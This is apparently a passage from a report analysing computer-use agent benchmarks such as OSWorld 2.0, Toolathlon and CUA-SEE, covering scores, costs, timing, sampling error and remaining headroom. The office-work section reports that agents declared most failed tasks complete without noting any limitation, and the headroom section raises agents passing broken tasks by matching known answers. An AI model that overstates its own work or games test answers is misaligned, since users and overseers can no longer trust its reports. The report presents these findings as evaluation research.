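| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release not stated | Not given | 70.57% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | August release with later fixes, including some that Anthropic proposed | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | Offline subset of the August release | Not given | 70.2% |
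| Leaderboard, higher row | Release not stated | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Leaderboard, lower row | Release not stated | 31.43% | 68.31% |

The 70.57% comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It is almost certainly a partial score, although Anthropic calls it a "first-attempt success rate", which sounds like full completion. Steel.dev, a website that tracks published agent results, notes that Anthropic's comparison gives Opus 4.8 a score of 55.7%. This is close to that model's partial score of 54.8% in June and far above its full completion rate of 20.6%.

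In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 replaced this result. Anthropic retested Opus 5 on the August task release, with later fixes from the benchmark's developers and the set-up and grading fixes Anthropic had reported to them. Opus 5's partial score rose by almost 5 points. Both results average five runs with a 500-step budget and the same judge, so the revised tasks and grading probably account for most of the increase. Anthropic warns that the new scores aren't directly comparable with those from earlier releases.

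OpenAI reports a partial score of 70.2% for Opus 5. According to its footnotes, the score covers only tasks that work without internet access. The benchmark's developers reproduced the Claude results for this subset under the official settings, without Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 72.6% to 70.2%. Anthropic reports 75.4% for Opus 5, but that figure can't be compared with Astra's 72.6% because they come from two different tests. Both companies disclosed their conditions.

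The two leaderboard rows are harder to explain, because both list maximum effort and several actions per turn. Steel.dev attributes the lower one to a run by Snorkel AI. The higher figure doesn't correspond to any whole number of tasks out of 108, since 47 would be 43.52% and 48 would be 44.44%. It matches 43 out of 97, so the run may have left out 11 tasks. If those tasks counted as failures, the rate would be 39.8%, close to Anthropic's 39.6%. This is only a guess, but it shows why a score should be reported with the number of tasks run. The 18.2% and 20.6% in the June results don't match a whole number out of 108 either.

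This model's full completion rate therefore ranges from 31.4% to 44.3%. Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 under identical conditions and measured a difference of only 2.1 points. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks.

### Judges, safeguards and crashed runs

The June OSWorld 2.0 tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and Anthropic later used Claude Opus 4.8. Only a small share of the score on this benchmark depends on model judges, so the change should matter mainly for full completion. The two sets of tests also used different task files, so comparing them doesn't show how much changing the judge affected the scores.

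The choice matters much more when a judge decides the whole result, as on the live-web tasks of Xue and colleagues, where WebJudge scored one agent 9 points lower than human graders did.

Safeguards can also lower a score. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0 with the safety filters that customers get, and gave the model zero on any task where a filter intervened. The resulting score is a fair measure of the product but may understate what the model can do.

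In Anthropic's evaluation of Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in which agents use software tools, Opus 4.8 took over after a refusal in 11 of 324 runs and completed some or all of the work. Those runs could still count as successes for Fable 5.1.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when the harness crashes. Toolathlon's public leaderboard counts runs that produced no trajectory as failures, including 11 of Opus 4.8's 324 runs. The model scores 76.2% on the leaderboard and 79.9% in Anthropic's own tests, a gap Anthropic attributes to these 11 runs. Aggarwal and colleagues repeat a run if the infrastructure fails but count it if the agent fails, which seems the fairest rule when the evaluator can tell the two apart.

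### Cost per completed task

The cost of an attempt can be misleading because many attempts fail. Cost per completed task accounts for this:

cost per completed task = average cost per attempt ÷ full completion rate

For the June results on OSWorld 2.0, this gives:

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Full completion | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per turn | $72.4 | 20.6% | $351 |
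| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per turn | $22.3 | 8.3% | $269 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per turn | $35.8 | 13.9% | $258 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per turn | $25.5 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per turn | $33.6 | 18.2% | $185 |
| MiniMax M3, one action per turn | $2.4 | 4.6% | $52 |

Opus 4.8 had the highest completion rate and was also the most expensive agent by this measure. It cost $38.8 more per attempt than batched Opus 4.7 and completed 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks, or about $1,600 for each additional completed task.

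MiniMax M3 finished only five of the 108 tasks, so it may be less of a bargain than it looks. Paying for more attempts wouldn't necessarily get the other 103 done, because some may be beyond its ability.

The formula also assumes that checking which attempts succeeded is free. If someone has to check every result at $20 each, the cost per completed task rises to $487 for MiniMax M3, $350 for GPT-5.5 and $295 for batched Opus 4.7. MiniMax M3 goes from the cheapest of the three to the most expensive because so many of its attempts fail.

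Costs change quickly, so they should be reported with a date. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues measured a cost of $7.39 per attempt for GPT-6 Astra at high effort, with a partial score of 75.0% on a selection of OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

### Time

In 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks. The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate should take a typical user less than 30 seconds. Planning and reviewing previous actions, which both rely on calls to a large language model, took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because every prompt included the run's history so far.

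Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out by hand how many steps each of the 369 OSWorld tasks needs. They weighted each success by the ratio of necessary steps to steps taken, so an agent that took 12 steps on a six-step task earned half credit. Leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

With this weighting, the score for Agent S2 running on Gemini 2.5 dropped from 41.4% to 28.2%. It dropped to 17.4% when the reference counted a group of actions that needed no new screenshot as a single step. UI-TARS-1.5 scored higher than Agent S2 before weighting, at 42.5%, but its weighted score was 23.7%.

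Steps are an imperfect measure of time, since one step may take a second and another a minute. The cua-speedrun platform therefore measures time directly, from when the agent receives the instruction until it stops, excluding set-up and grading. On OSWorld, Kimi K3 at maximum effort matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at high effort but took 4.4 times as long.

An agent can take longer to finish tasks when screenshots arrive sooner. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to less than 30 milliseconds, and GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots sometimes arrived before the application had responded, for instance before a "Save As" window opened, so the agent had to request another screenshot.

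Published times may also measure different things. OpenAI reports that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, based on simulated latency. Aggarwal and colleagues measured about 15 minutes at high effort on their own selection of tasks and machines. The two figures can't safely be compared without those details.

### Sampling error

Even with identical conditions, a score from 108 tasks is uncertain. The standard error of about 3.9 points for the best agent in June comes from the formula for a completion rate *p* on *n* tasks:

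√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.206 × 0.794 ÷ 108) ≈ 0.039

The 95% interval runs from about 13% to 28%. Cutting the standard error in half would require four times as many tasks.

Testing two agents on the same tasks allows a more precise comparison, but only if the results for each task are available. Suppose one agent finishes five more tasks than the other. If it completed everything the other did plus five more, the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good agents would be about 6%. If it completed nine tasks that the other failed and failed four that the other completed, the chance would be about 27%, even though the overall scores would be the same.

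Scores also vary when an agent repeats the same tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on 50 OSWorld tasks and got an average of 90.8%, with a variation of 1.8 points. The uncertainty from having only 50 tasks is larger, at about 4 points, and averaging more runs doesn't reduce it. More runs only reduce the error from variation between runs.

Reporting the best run instead of the average inflates a score. Steel.dev notes that Google's OSWorld 2.0 result for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the best of three will be about 1.5 points above the average.

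Smaller task sets make testing faster, but their scores don't replace those from the full benchmark. Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks and 52 of 63 OSWorld 2.0 tasks to reproduce the pattern of results on the larger sets. They checked each selection by predicting the results of an agent they hadn't used to choose the tasks. The OSWorld selection cut testing time by 85% and largely preserved the ranking of agents. Agents with new strengths and weaknesses might require a new selection.

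### Success once or every time

When an agent tries a task several times, "success" can mean that at least one attempt worked or that they all did. If every attempt at a task has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, then for *k* attempts:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- the chance of succeeding every time is *p*ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.8 and three attempts, these are 99.2% and 51.2%. Anthropic's Toolathlon results show a smaller gap:

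| Model | Average of single attempts | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |

The gap is smaller because the agents consistently solved some tasks and consistently failed others. Opus 4.8 solved 77 of the 108 tasks in every attempt, 18 in only some attempts and 13 in none. The ranking also depends on how many attempts must succeed. Opus 4.8 ranked first when one success was enough, while Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 tied for first when all three attempts had to succeed.

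The rate at which at least one attempt succeeds is useful when a program can pick out the correct attempt and the others do no harm. It doesn't suit a task such as paying a bill, where a second attempt may send the money twice. The rate at which every attempt succeeds is a better guide to whether someone can leave the agent unsupervised.

### What a score should be published with

The most reliable comparison is to run both agents under the same conditions, as Anthropic did when it retested Opus 5 and Fable 5 alongside Fable 5.1. For a comparison of published scores, both reports need to include:

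- the benchmark release, the subset and the exact number of tasks, with any changes to the tasks or grading
- the measure, such as full completion or partial score, and its formula
- the model version, reasoning effort and harness, and whether the evaluator chose the settings after seeing the results
- what the agent could see and use, including code tools, internet access and several actions per turn
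- the step budget, what counts as a step, and any limits on time or tokens
- the judge and the simulated user, with their versions
- the number of runs and whether the score is an average, the best run, or success in any or all attempts
- how the evaluator counted crashes, refusals and work completed by a fallback model
- the cost and time per attempt, with the date of the prices and what the clock included
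- the result of every task in every run, so that others can calculate the uncertainty
- who ran the test.

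## How much headroom is left

Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest score that valid tasks allow, which is usually somewhat below 100%. Agents have little headroom left on computer tasks that take a person a few minutes. On tasks that mostly take a skilled person more than an hour, the best agents still finish fewer than half.

### How scores rose on the older benchmarks

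In 2023, the best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested on WebArena completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. By late 2025, the agent described in *Surfer 2* had reached 69.6%. In the first OSWorld results, from April 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that OSWorld's maintainers have verified since the July 2025 repair. The best scores at five points were:

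| By the end of | Best single model | Best result of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 43.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 56.0% (Agent S2.5 with o3) |
| October 2025 | 62.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 69.9% (Agent S3 with GPT-5) |
| January 2026 | 63.3% (Kimi K2.5) | 72.6% (Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5) |
| April 2026 | 80.4% (Holo3) | 80.4% (Holo3) |
| August 7, 2026 | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent) |

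The single models worked from the screen, without code tools or an accessibility tree. The other agents combine a model with additional software. Intelligence-Indeed Agent could run code, for example, and the two Agent S3 results come from ten attempts at each task. Each of the two August scores comes from a single run. With about 360 tasks, a score of 86.0% has a standard error of almost 2 percentage points.

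### What the human scores mean

The human testers on both benchmarks were computer science students. Five graduate students attempted 170 of WebArena's tasks. About half of their failures were fairly small mistakes, such as giving the travel distance instead of the travel time. OSWorld's testers had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks, and the median task took them about two minutes.

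The 72.36% score is roughly what a capable beginner achieves on the first try. Someone who edits photos every day would presumably do much better on the GIMP tasks.

FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance* says AI overtook people in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Agent S3 had narrowly passed the students' score three months earlier, with ten attempts per task. Neither comparison is exact, because the agents did repaired versions of the tasks the students had done. Clearer instructions and fairer checkers might have raised the students' score too.

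An agent can also match the average human score without passing the same tasks. The students may have failed mostly where the software was unfamiliar. An agent with the same score could fail tasks that any office worker finds obvious and pass ones that most people fail, so an employer who replaced a person with the agent would get different mistakes.

Epoch AI interprets a near-perfect OSWorld score modestly, as a sign that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer.

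### Office work in the browser

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, wrote 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint for a new benchmark. The top models did so well that it published its findings instead, in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 8, 2026).

Each task gives the agent a short brief and some Office files in a real OneDrive folder. In one example, the agent must fill in a missing total in a small spreadsheet and save it. The grader, a program that doesn't use a language model, opens the saved file and checks that cell C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. Agents earn partial credit for each item they get right.

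The agents could use only the screen, the mouse and the keyboard. They got no accessibility tree and couldn't open the files directly. Office for the web draws much of its interface as an image, so the agents couldn't have read the spreadsheet's contents from the page's code either. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, plus 50 if the agent had to produce a second file. An agent could combine several actions in one call.

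GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% at maximum effort, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the missing points come from two of the 52 tasks, in which the agent has to follow a drawn line. On the other 50, Opus 5.5 lost no points and the other three models scored at least 99.5%. Opus 5.5's overall loss of about 2% therefore implies that it earned only about half the points on the two line-following tasks. That is a real weakness in its vision, but following a line is a small part of office work.

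Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. Five of the models, including the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving.

Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models tools to run code and view images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, bringing them close to a perfect score, and cost much less to run. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, with a median of ten source files each, code tools cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna. A company that wants an agent to edit spreadsheets therefore has little reason to make it click through Excel. The browser matters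 more for software that an agent can't operate through code.

The agents' reports were much less reliable than their work. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the task was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Trying again often didn't help, since for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

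It's fair to call operating Office in a browser "solved", at least for tasks of this length, but that doesn't cover everything people use Excel for. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-written tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate is only 15.8%, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, which also lists results from other benchmarks.

### OSWorld 2.0 since June

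In June 2026, the best agent on OSWorld 2.0 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. By September, the best results were 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, measured by Anthropic, and 44.33% for Claude Opus 5, the highest figure on the leaderboard, but that model scored lower in tests under other conditions.

The leaderboard and Steel.dev list these other recent results:

| Agent | Tester or source | Full completion | Partial score |
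|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Leaderboard | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.34% | 62.72% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Leaderboard | 26.85% | 62.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | Not given | 72.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, offline tasks only | Not given | 70.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, offline tasks only | Not given | 69.2% |

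Steel.dev lists no result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, so the best current agent may score higher than any of these figures.

Cheaper agents have also improved. MiniMax M3 completed 4.6% of the tasks in June, while the later M3.1 Flash completed almost six times as many. Simular reports that Sai costs $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in June, cost about $351 per completed task.

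The partial score has less room to rise. Fable 5.1 scores 77.9%, and its average on the tasks it didn't finish works out to about 62%, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8 in June. The tasks and grading changed in between, so some of this improvement may not come from the model. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows that high partial scores no longer require the full step budget. Yutori's own agent, Navigator n2, scored 62.0% with 300 steps, more than Opus 4.8 did with 500.

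### Long tasks and hidden information

In the June results in *OSWorld 2.0*, the full completion rate drops steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, or any of the longer ones.

The zero is less conclusive than it looks, because dividing 108 tasks by length leaves few in each group. If a group had 15 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would complete none of them about a fifth of the time. But the decline across the groups is clear enough, and it is consistent with a measure that fails the whole task for a single mistake, since agents have more chances to make one in longer tasks.

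Length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. Some tasks that people found easy were difficult for the agents. When the benchmark's developers reviewed individual runs by three agents, they found that the agents did worst on four of its ten types of difficulty:

- finding information that the instruction doesn't mention, such as an employee's details in an old report (43 tasks)
- keeping track of many items (43 tasks)
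- dealing with outdated or contradictory information (39 tasks)
- noticing changes that happen during the task (10 tasks).

In all four, the agent needs accurate information about things that aren't currently on the screen. An email the agent missed may affect an amount it entered a hundred steps earlier.

The raw scores don't show this pattern as clearly. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.5% on tasks with many items and 43.9% on tasks that require visual precision, such as rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing. A task can involve several types of difficulty, so a low average doesn't show which one caused it. The developers' closer review of individual runs is better evidence, although it also depends on judgment.

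Of the two leading agents in that comparison, GPT-5.5 did better on visual precision (51.2%) and on editing images, video and audio (47.0% compared with 44.0% for Opus 4.7). Opus 4.7 did better on tasks in which the agent should ask the user a question (52.0% compared with 43.1%), but there were only six of these.

Each agent spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing them. The developers think more self-checking would help considerably. That seems plausible given how many runs ended in a nearly correct state, but an agent also has to recognize that something is wrong, and the office study suggests that agents often don't.

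Newer models have since outperformed the ones that produced these results. Fable 5.1 completed about twice as many tasks as the best agent in June, so it must have overcome some of these difficulties, and its remaining failures may follow a different pattern.

### WebArena-Pro and professional work

*WebArena-Pro* extends WebArena's approach to 20 self-hosted applications and 300 tasks. Agents also have to understand audio and video, which earlier benchmarks of this kind left out. In the published results, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 37.0% of the tasks with 50 steps per task. No open-source model completed more than 27.7%.

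The 63-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and the maximum overstates the headroom for current agents, because the model is well behind them. Its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 is 30.6%, compared with 77.9% for Fable 5.1. The 50-step limit may also have lowered its score. Testing a late-2026 model would be much more informative. Artificial Analysis already considers other public browser benchmarks nearly saturated for the leading models.

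Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests long professional workflows. Agents can use the command line, write code and call APIs as well as use graphical software, which is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. On version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with a pass rate of 47.5%, but Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7% are too close behind for the results to establish which model is best.

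Recent progress includes lower costs as well as higher scores. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model, passed none of the tasks in that tier.

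For comparison, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 did work at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3% of the real paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Benchmarks like these require tasks with a result that someone can specify in advance and then grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that staff at Epoch AI do. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capabilities. One organization's work is a small sample, but the result suggests that a model can score high on benchmarks without doing acceptable work.

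### Real and apparent headroom

A score of 86.0% seems to leave 14 points of headroom, but some tasks may be impossible to pass. Suppose a share *f* of the tasks is broken and the checkers wrongly reject a share *r* of correct results on the rest. Even a perfect agent would then score only

(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)

If 10% of the tasks are broken, as Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found, and the checkers reject 3% of correct results, the highest achievable score is 0.9 × 0.97 = 87.3%. Fable 5, which is about 14 points short of 100%, would then have only about 1 point of real headroom left.

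Intelligence-Indeed Agent's score of 90.2% is above that ceiling. Perhaps later repairs fixed some of the tasks, or the checkers make fewer mistakes than in this example. Agents may also pass some broken tasks by giving the wrong answer that the checker expects. OSWorld's tasks and reference answers have been public for years, so developers could tune an agent to them, intentionally or not. The last few points on an old benchmark may therefore reflect knowledge of the benchmark more than skill with computers.

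Scores that stop rising are another sign of a ceiling. A table from R&D World (2026) lists OSWorld-Verified scores of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 85.0% for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the same table, scores on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, rise from 69.2% for Opus 4.8 to 80.3% for Mythos 5.

The two versions of OSWorld show the same contrast. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, in separate tests. On OSWorld 2.0, with both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, while results for Opus 5 range from 31.4% to 44.3%. Opus 5 is clearly better at using a computer, but scores on the older benchmark no longer reflect the difference. The remaining OSWorld-Verified tasks either are mostly faulty or require something that didn't improve between the two models.

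An agent that scores 86.0% fails about 50 of the 361 commonly used tasks. To find out how many of these are real headroom, researchers could have a person who knows the software attempt each one and see whether the checker accepts a correct result. Even if these tasks take several times longer than the usual two minutes, this would take a day or two. Tasks that the person passes are real headroom, and the maintainers could repair or remove the others.

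OSWorld 2.0 surely has faults too. Opus 5 earned almost 5 more points of partial credit when Anthropic retested it on corrected tasks. But two people had completed each task before the benchmark's release, so most of the headroom should be real. Even if faults kept a perfect agent from completing more than 90% of the tasks, Fable 5.1 would still be 48 points short of that limit.

### Making tasks harder

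The simplest way to create a harder benchmark is to keep only the tasks that current agents fail, but this also keeps the broken ones. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 tasks, 30 of which are impossible, and the best agent completes 95% of the other 970. It fails about 49 valid tasks and all 30 impossible ones. If the designer keeps only these failures, the new benchmark looks very hard, but the share of impossible tasks has risen from 3% to 38%.

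Artificial Analysis ran into the limits of this approach when it tried to save its office benchmark. It made tasks harder until a model failed, removed shortcuts, and enlarged the parts of tasks that had caused errors. None of these methods produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. Continuing to add lines to follow, for instance, would have turned the benchmark into a test of visual perception.

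OSWorld 2.0 instead gets its difficulty from longer, more connected work, and WebArena-Pro gets its difficulty partly from a wider range of software and media. These methods are sounder because they start from what people do at a computer. They also take a lot of work, since someone has to write and check each task.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, automated the process. Their system, CUA-SEE, started with 100 OSWorld tasks and rewrote them in four rounds:

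1. Several agents attempt each task, and the system sorts tasks by whether all, some or none of the agents succeed. It sets aside runs that failed because of a technical fault.
2. An AI agent proposes a harder version that keeps the core of the original task. The new version has to add something that code can check separately, and the system rejects it if it would need more than 85% of the step budget.
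3. Another AI agent updates the checker, keeping, changing, removing or adding individual checks.
4. A third agent, which can't see the checker, produces a finished state for the task. The checker has to accept this state and reject the starting state.

A task to change one item in a document might become a task to change eight, each to its own value, while leaving the rest alone. The system rates such demands on seven scales, including precision, number of items and procedure length.

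Three agents guided the rewriting: Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5, which had no influence on the new tasks. The averages for all five agents were:

| Tasks | Full completion | Partial score | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OSWorld tasks | 77.6% | 77.6% | 19.5 |
| Round 1 | 35.8% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Round 2 | 31.8% | 59.7% | 32.7 |
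| Round 3 | 23.0% | 54.0% | 37.4 |
| Round 4 | 16.4% | 47.5% | 39.3 |

The tasks also became more varied. By the fourth round, they used 464 different software operations, up from 127.

### Whether the added difficulty is fair

More than two-thirds of CUA-SEE's drop in full completion came in the first round, when both the tasks and the grading changed. The original tasks used OSWorld's own checkers, while the new ones averaged almost five separate checks per task, all of which have to pass. Some of that round's 42-point drop may therefore come from stricter grading. The later decline, from 35.8% to 16.4%, is better evidence that the tasks got harder, because the type of checker stayed the same.

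Another concern is the step budget, which was 50 in every round. In the fourth round, Qwen-3.7-Plus used an average of 47.1 steps, so many of its runs must have reached the limit or come close to it. An agent that could have finished in 60 steps would count as failing, so part of the added difficulty is a shortage of steps. Wang and colleagues could test this by rerunning the last round with a limit of 100.

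The new tasks are clearly harder for agents in general, though they may be slightly harder for the three agents whose results guided the rewriting. Partial scores fell by 31 to 35 points for those three and by 24 and 27 points for the other two. However, the other two had started lower, and all five ended fairly close together.

The third AI agent's finished state shows that the checker will accept at least one result, but not that someone could reach that result with the mouse and keyboard in 50 steps, or that a person reading the instruction would understand what it required.

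The checkers make mistakes too. People agreed with them on 84.0% of 400 runs by Kimi-K2.6, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds. Even the last round's 11% disagreement matters a lot, because Kimi-K2.6 completed only 19% of the tasks in that round. Its true rate would be 30% if all the disputed runs were false failures and 8% if they were all false passes.

Making tasks harder can make agents more difficult to tell apart. The five agents' full completion rates spanned 21 percentage points on the original tasks (68% to 89%), but only 6 in the fourth round (13% to 19%). Their partial scores also moved closer together. The first or second round might be more useful than the fourth for comparing these agents.

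CUA-SEE has a second mode that avoids this problem by looking for the point where a particular agent starts to fail. It gives the agent a harder version of the task after a clear success and an easier one after a clear failure. This is a good way to find what an agent can't do yet. But because each agent gets different tasks, the results can't replace a shared benchmark for comparing agents.

The best way to check whether the new tasks are fair would be to have people who know the software attempt a sample of them under the same conditions as the agents. If they completed 90% of the fourth-round tasks, almost all of the gap between the agents' 16.4% and a perfect score would be real headroom. If they completed 40%, most of that gap would be due to the tasks, the checkers or the step limit.
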